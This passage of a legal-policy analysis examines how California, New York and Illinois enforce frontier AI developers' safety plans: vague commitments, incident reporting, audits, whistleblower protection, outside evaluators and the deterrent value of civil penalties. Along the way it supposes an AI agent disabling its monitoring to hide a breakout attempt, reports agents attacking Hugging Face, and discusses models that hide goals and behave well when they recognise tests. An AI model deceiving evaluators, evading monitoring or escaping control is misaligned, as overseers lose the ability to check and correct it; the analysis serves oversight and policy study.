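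The reasoning behind these clauses has some merit. If a careless company already offers a dangerous capability, a careful one that withholds it may lose customers without making anyone safer. The argument is strongest when the rival's model is equally capable and available to anyone. It is much weaker for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled model adds a new danger even if one already exists.

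Under SB 53, a competitor clause would be legally more useful to a company than revising its plan, because a developer that used the clause would still be following its plan and would not have to publish a modified version or a justification. The least careful company could then set the standard for others. If Alder released a model without safeguards, Birch could invoke its clause and drop its own safeguards, and a third company could cite both to do the same, without any of them breaking its plan. Stelling and colleagues warn of this collective weakening.

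A plan can have the same effect less openly if it measures danger against whatever is already available, because the comparison gets easier to pass as other companies release stronger models. OpenAI's plan avoids this in one place, Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons, which measures the help a model gives a novice against a fixed baseline of the tools available in 2021. The lowest cyber tier refers to "publicly available resources" without a fixed date.

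### Whether the duty rewards vague promises

Critics can point out that the duty makes every precise commitment a liability. Birch's careful plan is therefore legally riskier than the vague plan of its imaginary rival, Alder. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that a violation would be embarrassing for OpenAI because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He meant that companies have no excuse for breaking rules they wrote themselves, but a company's lawyers might conclude that it should write fewer rules.

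The record so far fits this prediction but does not prove it. xAI removed its numbers within six months of the law taking effect. OpenAI's plan has many phrases that leave the decision to OpenAI, and the company promises only that it "may solicit" outside experts' views. The accusation in September was possible because OpenAI had written down tiers. But Stelling and colleagues found similar wording in plans from before SB 53 took effect, so the law cannot have created the habit. They accept that some of this wording may be a practical response to technical uncertainty, since a company that does not know what its next model will be able to do has honest reasons to avoid firm commitments.

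OpenAI's wording about autonomy could be read in two ways, and in February the Midas Project accused the company of violating it under one of them. Ambiguous promises are risky because a court may choose the stricter reading. A discretionary promise, such as "may consider", clearly leaves the decision to the company. The duty therefore gives developers a reason to write clearly, but they can satisfy it by clearly reserving the right to decide.

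Even a discretionary plan usually contains some procedures that a court can enforce. OpenAI's plan, for example, commits it to document why a model's risks are acceptable, and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The attorney general can demand the document. If it does not exist, or if it shows that staff thought the risk unacceptable and the company deployed the model anyway, the company has clearly breached its plan. This constrains a reckless or disorganised company, but does little to constrain one that sincerely accepts too much risk and keeps good records.

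Defenders of California's law can also cite the subjects it requires plans to cover, but this requirement does more to stop developers from omitting a subject than from addressing it vaguely. New York's requirement for detail should do more to prevent vagueness. OpenAI's plan probably has risk tiers because the EU Code requires them, but California benefits from that requirement only as long as developers use the same document to comply with both its law and the Code.

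Public comparison is a better answer in principle, because it can reward a company for promising more. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Clear limits also make it easier for outsiders to notice when a company later weakens its plan. But the reward is uncertain, and a company's lawyers can't ignore a penalty. xAI replaced its lax but checkable condition on dishonest answers, even though outsiders could evaluate it more easily than the new text.

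The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may give companies more reason to define vague terms. An auditor who has to decide whether a company applied "appropriate" safeguards will want to know what the company meant by the word, and the company may find it easier to write a standard than to argue about the meaning every year. But the auditor cannot insist that the standard be strict, and the company could keep it in an internal manual that the public never sees.

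These replies only partly answer the objection. They make it harder for a developer to publish an empty plan or ignore the plan it has, and they give it some reason to be specific, but none of them makes a demanding promise legally safer than a weak one. Legislators could do that in two ways, neither of which is in SB 53. They could set a minimum for the promises themselves, as the EU has begun to do, or treat a company more leniently when it falls short of a commitment that went well beyond the minimum.

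## How a breach comes to light

A developer carries out most of its safety plan internally, so outsiders rarely see a breach. The Midas Project could tell from OpenAI's system cards that the risk tiers were missing, but not whether OpenAI had estimated the risks privately.

The riskiest work may also be the least visible. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that developers often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never released. OpenAI had also turned off the safeguards that normally block high-risk hacking, to measure the agents' full ability.

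California's attorney general can subpoena a company's records, as he did with OpenAI in September, but first needs a reason to look. That reason may come from an auditor, an employee, an outside evaluator or the developer's own reports to the state.

### Incident reports

The states set different deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident, meaning an event of one of the four kinds listed in their statutes:

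| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | Learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
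| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Yearly anonymised summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | From January 2029 |

Governor Hochul had proposed that New York adopt California's 15-day reporting deadline and require a report only once an incident had definitely taken place. Legislative leaders insisted on a 72-hour deadline and on requiring a report once a developer reasonably believed an incident had occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

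The test of reasonable belief may matter more than the number of days. Suppose Birch, the imaginary developer with the careful plan, finds evidence in its logs on a Monday that an agent may have disabled its monitoring software to hide an attempt to break out. Its engineers take three weeks to confirm this. In New York, the 72 hours would probably start that Monday. In California, Birch could argue that it discovered the incident only when the engineers finished, and then take another 15 days to report it.

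A reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer never notices the incident, and a developer with weak monitoring will notice fewer. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by letting members of the public, which should include victims, report incidents too. But the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports, can choose whether to review the public's.

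An incident report is also a poor guide to whether the developer broke its plan. Under California's act, the developer must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model, but doesn't have to state whether it had followed its plan. For a breach to come to light this way, an official would have to compare the report with the plan, suspect a breach and pass the report on to the attorney general. The act permits officials to pass reports on but does not require it. Illinois avoids this last step by having developers report directly to its attorney general.

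The public sees almost none of this, because California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. Before the office shares an incident report with other officials, it must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. Even legislators may receive redacted copies, according to CalMatters (2025). The yearly summary must also leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret. It may contain little detail, because there are only about five large developers to report on and almost any useful description of an incident could identify the company.

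SB 53 does not require Cal OES to release any figures before that first summary. The office's web page for developers' reports, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains how to file through a secure portal but gives no count of the reports received. Jonathan Snow testified in August that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, but his testimony concerned only that event.

Developers use the same portal to send their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, which could alert the state before anything goes wrong. But each developer summarizes its own assessment, so if the assessment missed a danger, the summary will be wrongly reassuring. In New York, unlike California, the office must agree to any schedule other than every three months, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

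### Audits

An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises even if nothing went wrong that year. Illinois will require yearly audits from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later.

The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that covers the plan, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as a check on the whole act, but the act's wording is narrower. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to look for incidents that the company failed to report. The auditor would still have to check whether the company followed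 its own procedures for identifying incidents, because those procedures are part of the plan.

An audit could work well for a plan like Birch's. The auditor could compare the log of the simulated attacks, the outside firm's confirmation and the release date. If Birch had released a model before the firm confirmed its safeguards, the auditor would have to describe this as a material deviation, explain it and recommend improvements. Birch would have to publish the report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it and send a copy to the attorney general, so the state would learn of the breach even if it had not suspected one.

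To keep the auditor independent, the act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and can hire a more lenient one next year. Audits of company accounts have the same problem, but there professional bodies and regulators discipline bad auditors. The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those standards come from financial auditing and give little guidance on judging a test for bioweapons knowledge.

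The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The developer also redacts the finished report. If the attorney general asks to see the report, the act requires the developer to provide only the redacted version. Yet the act also exempts any unredacted audit report in the attorney general's possession from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected the office to obtain one sometimes, presumably by subpoena. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward.

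Illinois may also find few qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins doubts that financial auditors know enough about AI safety, or that AI safety researchers have enough audit experience and independence. The delay until 2028 gives firms time to combine the two kinds of expertise.

New York, like California, considered requiring audits but dropped the requirement. California's legislators had removed theirs from SB 53 by the time the Assembly's privacy committee met on 11 September 2025. They most likely did so in the amendments of 5 September, which gave the act its present form, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists four requirements of the original RAISE Act, including third-party review of the safety plan. It is less clear when New York's legislators removed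 that requirement, but the amended act of March 2026 does not require audits.

Both laws require a developer to describe in its plan how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. As Latham & Watkins explain, the developer words this commitment itself. Summaries of the two laws can easily give the opposite impression.

California may return to audits. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system for independent safety audits of AI models and to explore further requirements for the most advanced developers, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

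### Employees

An employee may know of a breach that no report mentions. SB 53 protects *covered employees*, those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against covered employees for disclosing information, or use a policy or contract to stop them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection applies to disclosures made to the attorney general, a federal authority, one of the employee's managers, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem.

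Failing to follow the plan violates SB 53, so a covered engineer at Birch could report that the company had skipped a planned test without having to show that anyone was in danger. A product engineer who learned of the skipped test by chance would not be a covered employee and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who has made one, and share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter. If a director is accused in a disclosure, the developer does not share it with that director. From 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly anonymised summary of employees' reports.

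An employee who sues for retaliation has a fairly good chance of getting past the first stage, which requires showing that the protected disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can meanwhile issue an injunction against the retaliation, and must consider whether the company's conduct would scare other employees out of speaking up.

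OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows that it matters a great deal who receives the information. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

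The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

As safety researchers, the three were quite possibly covered employees, depending on their exact duties. But METR is a private organisation, so it is not among the recipients listed in SB 53. If OpenAI fired them only for what they told METR, or how they told it, the act's protection would probably not apply, even if they had revealed a serious breach of the plan. A policy restricting contact with METR would not break the act's ban on silencing employees either.

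The researchers would have a better case if they had raised a specific danger or violation with their managers and could show that this contributed to their dismissals. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them anyway for mishandling information. Evidence that it had fired other people for similar conduct would help its defense considerably.

Legislators could add approved outside evaluators to the list of recipients. Developers would object that their staff could then hand over trade secrets and later claim to have been reporting a safety concern. A narrower rule could protect disclosures only when the company has already given the evaluator access to the same kind of information.

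### Outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outsiders more access that autumn, though neither SB 53 nor the other state laws required it. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared these staff to resident bank examiners, government officials who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

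OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

People with this kind of access could discover problems that would not appear in any system card, such as staff routinely ignoring a monitoring alert. They could also check whether a company is following its plan during the work, whereas an Illinois auditor may arrive months later.

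Comparing METR to a bank examiner makes the companies look more closely supervised than they are. A bank examiner works for the state, has legal powers over the bank and can stay without its consent, while METR is there by agreement. An evaluator whose scope the developer has to accept may never see the part of the company where a breach happens. SB 53's ban on silencing contracts protects only employees, so an evaluator's agreement may include confidentiality terms that would be unlawful in a safety researcher's contract.

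Redactions can also remove the most important evidence. METR's October review of Anthropic's safety claims drew in part on examples that the public version leaves out, so the public can read METR's conclusion but can't check the reasons for it. The attorney general could presumably subpoena the full text, but would first have to realise that the missing passages were worth demanding.

Access that a developer voluntarily gives outside evaluators can become a legal duty if the developer writes it into its plan. Even if the developer doesn't, its transparency reports must state how far outside evaluators were involved, so an evaluator's sudden absence from those reports would be a useful warning.

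### Claims that tests cannot verify

Even an evaluator with plenty of access may be unable to check some of developers' claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but cannot show that it has no hidden goal. A model that hides such a goal during a test produces the same test results as a model without one.

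Suppose investigators think a model is as likely as not to have a hidden goal. If the model would pass a test with or without the goal, a pass leaves the chance at 50 percent. If a model with the goal would show signs of it in one test out of five, ten independent tests without any sign would cut the chance to about 10 percent. But the tests are not independent if the model can recognise them, because it may then behave well in all ten.

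Seth and Sankarapu call a claim *fragile* if outsiders cannot check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. They want evaluators to examine a model's internal workings as well. In one experiment they cite, simple detectors trained on a model's internal signals caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. These detectors need access to the model's weights and internal signals, which independent evaluators don't normally have. Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are not yet good enough to settle the question alone.

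The paper's criticism of SB 53 is somewhat unfair. It wrongly says that the act's drafters dropped civil penalties. It also says that the act presumes a kind of access to models that independent evaluators lack, but the act requires a developer to describe how it assesses risk, not to prove that a model has no hidden goals. The paper's main argument still applies to claims that developers make voluntarily. For instance, OpenAI's top tier for loss of control covers a model that evades human control in ways monitoring cannot reliably detect, so a clean monitoring record is very weak evidence that a model is below that tier.

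The attorney general usually has to prove what the company did, which is much easier to check than a model's goals. Records and witnesses can show whether Birch ran its test on 40 networks. A plan can also rely on safeguards that should work even if the model is deceptive, such as a test environment with no internet connection. An auditor can inspect that environment without knowing the model's goals.

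This answers the objection for most promises, but not for those that depend on a finding about the model. A developer might promise to add safeguards only if it determines that a model is deceptive. If its tests cannot detect skilful deception, it may never determine this. It would still have complied with the wording of its promise, so neither an auditor nor a court would find a breach.

### New York's new office

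New York's Department of Financial Services will run the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). On 21 September 2026, just over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect, the governor announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, as deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office has since opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

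The office should have less trouble finding money than staff. Each large developer pays a share of the office's running costs, so it does not depend entirely on the state budget. A developer that fails to register or leaves false information uncorrected faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

DIGIT will receive incident reports and internal-use summaries, monitor compliance, write rules and recommend changes to the law. It can also pass incident reports on to the attorney general. Davis Wright Tremaine describes no power that would let DIGIT's staff enter a developer's offices or read its test records at will, as food inspectors can. DIGIT will mostly know what developers choose to tell it, unless it uses its rules to ask for more.

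On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for investigations. According to StateScoop, its duties also cover chatbots that talk to suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and AI-generated intimate images. Those cases have identifiable victims who complain, so they could easily take up most of the unit's time. James's office has also publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development.

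California has set up less, though its Office of Emergency Services has gained some expertise. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's study of the act, now works there. In that study, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger network of organisations able to evaluate AI models.

Narayan proposes that the states share the reports they receive through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. New York could do this without a new law. An incident reported to New York within 72 hours could then reach California long before California's 15-day deadline.

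## Civil penalties and what they deter

California's maximum penalty for breaking a safety plan is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company with revenue of billions of dollars a month. Whether it deters such a company depends mainly on how many violations a court counts, how likely the state is to catch a breach, and what other consequences a breach would have.

### The penalty clauses

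Under California's SB 53, a large developer must pay a penalty for any of four failures: failing to publish or send a required document that complies with the act, making a false or misleading statement that the act bans, failing to report a critical safety incident, or failing to comply with its own plan. The amount is "dependent upon the severity of the violation", but the act doesn't define severity or set a minimum. A court could therefore order a few thousand dollars for a late document and the $1 million maximum for releasing a model that had failed the developer's own tests.

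The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which became the amended RAISE Act, penalizes the same failures, with the same maximum for a first violation, but allows up to $3 million for each "subsequent" one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* sets the same amounts and adds a fifth failure, not having the yearly audit. Illinois also pays the penalties into a fund named for the attorney general, which may give that office slightly more reason to sue.

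Neither New York nor Illinois defines "subsequent". Suppose a developer breaks its plan in March and again in June, and the attorney general sues over both breaches in September. If "subsequent" means later, the June breach carries a penalty of up to $3 million. The developer would argue that the higher maximum applies only after a court has penalised an earlier breach. The first reading is probably better, because neither statute mentions an earlier judgment.

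The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission may fine a model provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a company that took proper care could escape a fine for an honest mistake. SB 53 makes no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its safety plan.

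| Law | Maximum penalty | Who sets the amount |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A court, in a suit by the attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each subsequent one | A court, in a suit by the attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each subsequent one | A court, in a suit by the attorney general |
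| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission; the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

### How the maximums fell

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set the maximum penalty at a percentage of the cost of the computing power used to train the model: 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. The penalty would have applied only if the violation had caused injury, property damage, theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53's penalty is far smaller but can be imposed even when a violation causes no harm.

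The New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, the RAISE Act as introduced, took a similar approach. It set the maximum penalty at 5 percent of the total computing cost of the developer's frontier models, and 15 percent for a later violation. This kind of penalty grows with spending, so a company that spends ten times as much on training faces ten times the maximum penalty. But usually only the developer knows what it spent, so the bill also required developers to report the figure every year.

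By June 2025 New York had switched to fixed maximums. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 1047's percentages give exactly these amounts for a model that cost $100 million to train, which was generally the lowest cost that bill covered. New York's legislators may have taken the amounts from that calculation.

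| Bill | Maximum penalty | Most that one violation could cost if training took $1 billion of computing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $300 million |
| RAISE Act as introduced | 5% of computing cost, then 15% | $150 million |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | $10 million, then $30 million | $30 million |
| SB 53 before the amendments of September 2025 | $10 million | $10 million |
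| SB 53 as signed | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* presents New York's final cut to its penalties as a way to bring them closer to California's. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final vote, lists the reduction of California's penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the recent amendments but gives no reason for it. Most of the other listed amendments also narrowed the bill, so the reduction was probably part of a general bargain with its opponents.

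Three business groups (CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association) still objected. In a letter that the analysis quotes, they called $1 million "excessive" for "a possible paperwork error". They asked the legislature to concentrate enforcement on material failures and to give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation without paying a penalty, but it did neither.

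The groups' complaint about paperwork is weak, because $1 million is only the maximum and a court must consider how serious the violation was. A right to cure would make sense for a missing web page, but it would work badly for the promises that matter most. Birch, the imaginary developer with the careful plan, could release a model without the outside check it had promised, wait to see whether anyone noticed, and then arrange the check within 60 days. If Birch had published the model's weights, thousands of people might already have copies.

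### How many violations

None of the three states defines a violation. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI released three models without reporting the risk tiers in its plan. The attorney general could count one violation for each release, for a total of three, or one for each of four risk categories in each release, for a total of twelve. Counting each day that each release went uncorrected would give 300 violations after 100 days.

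| Method of counting | Violations | Maximum under SB 53 | Maximum at New York's amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By release | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| By risk category in each release | 12 | $12 million | $34 million |
| By day, if each release went uncorrected for 100 days | 300 | $300 million | $898 million |

The last column is only for comparison, since New York's law is not yet in force. It also assumes that "subsequent" just means later.

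Counting by release is the most natural method, because OpenAI made a separate decision each time it released a model. One could argue for counting by category, because a company could assess a model for cyberattacks and weapons but skip loss of control, so each assessment is a separate promise. Even that method would give nine violations rather than twelve, because OpenAI's plan has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which leaves three categories.

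Counting each day as a separate violation is harder to defend. New York and Illinois charge developers $1,000 "for each day" they fail to file a disclosure statement, but include no daily penalty for broken plans, which suggests that their legislators left it out deliberately. California's law has no daily penalty at all. A daily count is easier to defend when a company must keep a promise continuously. If Birch promised to monitor its agents around the clock and switched the monitoring off for 90 days, the attorney general could reasonably say that it broke the promise again every day.

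The attorney general might also try to count one missing assessment as two violations, a breach of the plan and an incomplete transparency report. A court might accept that if the company had both skipped the assessment and hidden that it did so, but would probably resist if the only fault was a label missing from a system card.

California's courts have faced the same problem under consumer protection laws, which set a maximum penalty for "each violation" without defining a violation. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill Corp.)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation per customer, however many false statements each had heard. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), the trial judge calculated the penalty for an online shop's misleading price comparisons by the day, and an appeals court upheld the total of $6.8 million. In *People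 v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court approved about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications.

The courts have not settled on one formula for counting violations. They consider the kind of violation, the number of victims and how often the defendant repeated the conduct. *Overstock* gives the attorney general a precedent for counting by day, but the laws in that case generally allow only $2,500 per violation, so a court must count many violations before the total matters to a large company. SB 53's maximum is 400 times as high, and a judge would probably be more cautious about multiplying it.

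Counting more violations would not necessarily raise the penalty. A judge who thought $3 million was right for the missing tiers could order $1 million for each of three releases or $10,000 for each of 300 days. The counting method matters only when the judge wants a larger penalty than a low count allows.

Constitutional law also limits how large a civil penalty can be. In *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), California's Supreme Court found a $17,300 penalty excessive for a landlord who had cut off a tenant's utilities. The statute required $100 for each of 173 days, and the court objected partly because the law gave the judge no discretion and put no limit on how long the penalty could run. SB 53 does give the judge discretion, and a company with revenue above $500 million would find it hard to argue that it could not pay.

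A plan's wording can also affect the number of violations. If Birch promises that staff will review "each agent's log" and they skip 1,000 logs, the attorney general can argue for 1,000 violations. If Birch promises only to "review agent activity", the same lapse looks more like a single violation.

### When a penalty deters

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated the decision to break a rule as a comparison of costs and benefits. A company that cares only about money will obey if the expected loss from a breach is greater than the gain. If *p* is the probability of a sanction, *L* the total loss that follows and *G* the gain from the breach, the sanction deters when

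*p* × *L* > *G*.

The less likely a sanction is, the larger it must be to deter a breach. A state can therefore deter the same breach by catching more offenders or by imposing heavier penalties on those it catches. Becker pointed out that catching offenders costs public money, while a higher fine costs the state very little. California has capped its fines and, without audits or inspectors, has not spent much on catching offenders.

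Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, a company brings in $1 million about every eight minutes. Suppose a developer of this size skipped a promised test to release a model a week early, and gained a full week's revenue by doing so, about $1.3 billion. If the chance of a sanction was 50 percent, the total loss would have to exceed about $2.6 billion to deter the breach, equivalent to 2,600 violations at California's maximum of $1 million each.

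A week's revenue is much more than the company would gain. The company has to pay for computing and staff, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Customers would also have kept paying for older models during the delay. Suppose instead that the new model raises revenue by 10 percent and the company keeps half of the increase after costs. The week is then worth about $65 million, and the loss needed to deter the breach falls to $130 million, which is still 130 full penalties. The figure could be too low if reaching the market before a rival wins customers who stay for years.

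A 50 percent chance of a sanction is a high estimate. Someone has to discover the breach, the attorney general has to decide to sue, and the court has to find a violation. If the chances of these three steps are 40, 50 and 80 percent, the chance of a penalty is only 16 percent, and the necessary loss rises to about $400 million. The attorney general may also prefer other cases. The Assembly analysis put the cost of extra enforcement staff in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars "at a minimum", so a suit over one violation might recover little more than the state spent on it.

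By the same calculation, a $1 million penalty with a 50 percent chance of being imposed deters any breach worth less than $500,000 to the company. That should include most paperwork violations, because it costs very little to file an incident report, explain a change to the plan or publish a risk tier that staff have already worked out. The business groups objected most to penalties for paperwork errors, which are the violations that $1 million is large enough to deter. The penalty is far too small to make a company delay a valuable release.

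The EU's maximum fine is closer to the penalty needed under the model. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, its turnover would be $68 billion, and 3 percent of that is about $2 billion. But the fine depends on the previous year's turnover, which may be much lower for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, and four quarters at that rate would limit the fine to about $170 million.

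### Losses beyond the penalty

In Becker's model, deterrence depends on the developer's whole loss, and the penalty may be the smallest part of it. If a court found that a developer had broken its own safety plan, cautious customers such as banks and hospitals might leave, investors might demand better terms, and researchers might work elsewhere. Supporters of SB 53 can fairly say that comparing $1 million with a week's revenue leaves out these other losses.

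Research on other industries suggests that the damage to a company's reputation depends on whom it has wronged. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found that American companies caught falsifying their accounts lost about seven and a half times as much through damaged reputation as they paid in legal penalties. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' market value fell by about as much as their legal costs, leaving little sign of a reputational loss. The likely explanation is that investors and customers punish a company that deceives them, but most victims of pollution do no business with the polluter.

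As with pollution, most of the people a catastrophe would hurt have no dealings with the developer. A bank that uses a chatbot to answer customers may not care much whether the developer skipped a test for bioweapons knowledge. It would care more if the developer had lied to it about safety, or if an escaped agent could attack the bank's own network. Fear for its reputation is therefore likely to deter a developer more from lying about its plan than from breaking it. A developer may also be able to settle a case without admitting a breach, which would leave customers with no finding to react to.

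A developer that breaches its plan could owe far more in a negligence suit than in civil penalties, because the $1 million maximum does not apply to damages. A person injured by a model could cite the breach as evidence of carelessness. California courts generally let juries consider a company's own safety rules when deciding how much care the company owed.

Only someone who has suffered a loss can claim damages, however. If a developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong, nobody has a loss to recover, even though the developer took the same risk as one whose model caused a disaster. The damage from a catastrophe could also exceed everything the developer owns. It would then go bankrupt before paying for all the harm, so even unlimited liability would not make it bear the full cost of the risk.

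These wider losses might well reach $130 million for a serious, public breach, especially at a company about to sell shares. They are much less likely to reach that amount if only an expert can understand the breach.

### When a fine becomes a price

A fine that is too small to deter may even do harm. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six of them introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled at those six centres and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, but began to see lateness as a service they could buy once there was a fine.

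A developer could come to see its safety plan in the same way. Before 2026, a developer that broke a published commitment broke a promise to the public but faced no fixed penalty. If the penalty is now at most $1 million, a manager under pressure to release a model might treat it as part of the launch budget.

The comparison is limited because a parent could pay the day-care centre with no lawsuit and no suggestion of having broken the law, while a developer pays under SB 53 only after the attorney general has taken it to court. The parents were also individuals acting out of courtesy, whereas large companies have lawyers whose job is to keep them within the law. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors may not knowingly let a company break the law for profit. That should discourage a board from openly budgeting for violations, but it does little to stop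 a manager from interpreting the plan in whatever way is convenient.

Raising SB 53's maximum fine would give developers even more reason to write vague plans. With the current low maximum, Birch takes only a small financial risk by writing a precise one. The EU can threaten larger fines with less risk of encouraging vague plans, because its Code has stricter requirements for what a plan must contain.

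### Penalties so far

No developer appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 in the eleven months since it took effect. The attorney general's complaint against OpenAI asks for civil penalties under the state's unfair competition law rather than SB 53. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the state is also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws, so other cases may follow. New York and Illinois cannot yet penalise anyone for breaking a plan.

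The EU has had the power to fine model providers only since August 2026 and does not appear to have used it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described incidents at AI companies as the first test of the Commission's new powers. The detailed procedure for fines was still a draft that month. Under the draft, according to Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026), the Commission would have five years to act, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

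California's attorney general probably has much less time. SB 53 sets no deadline for a suit, so the state's general one-year limit on suits for penalties owed to the public is likely to apply. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the subject of the Midas Project's earlier accusation, in early February 2026. Unless a court decided that the year began later, the attorney general would have until early February 2027 to seek a penalty for that release.

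## Injunctions and court-ordered changes

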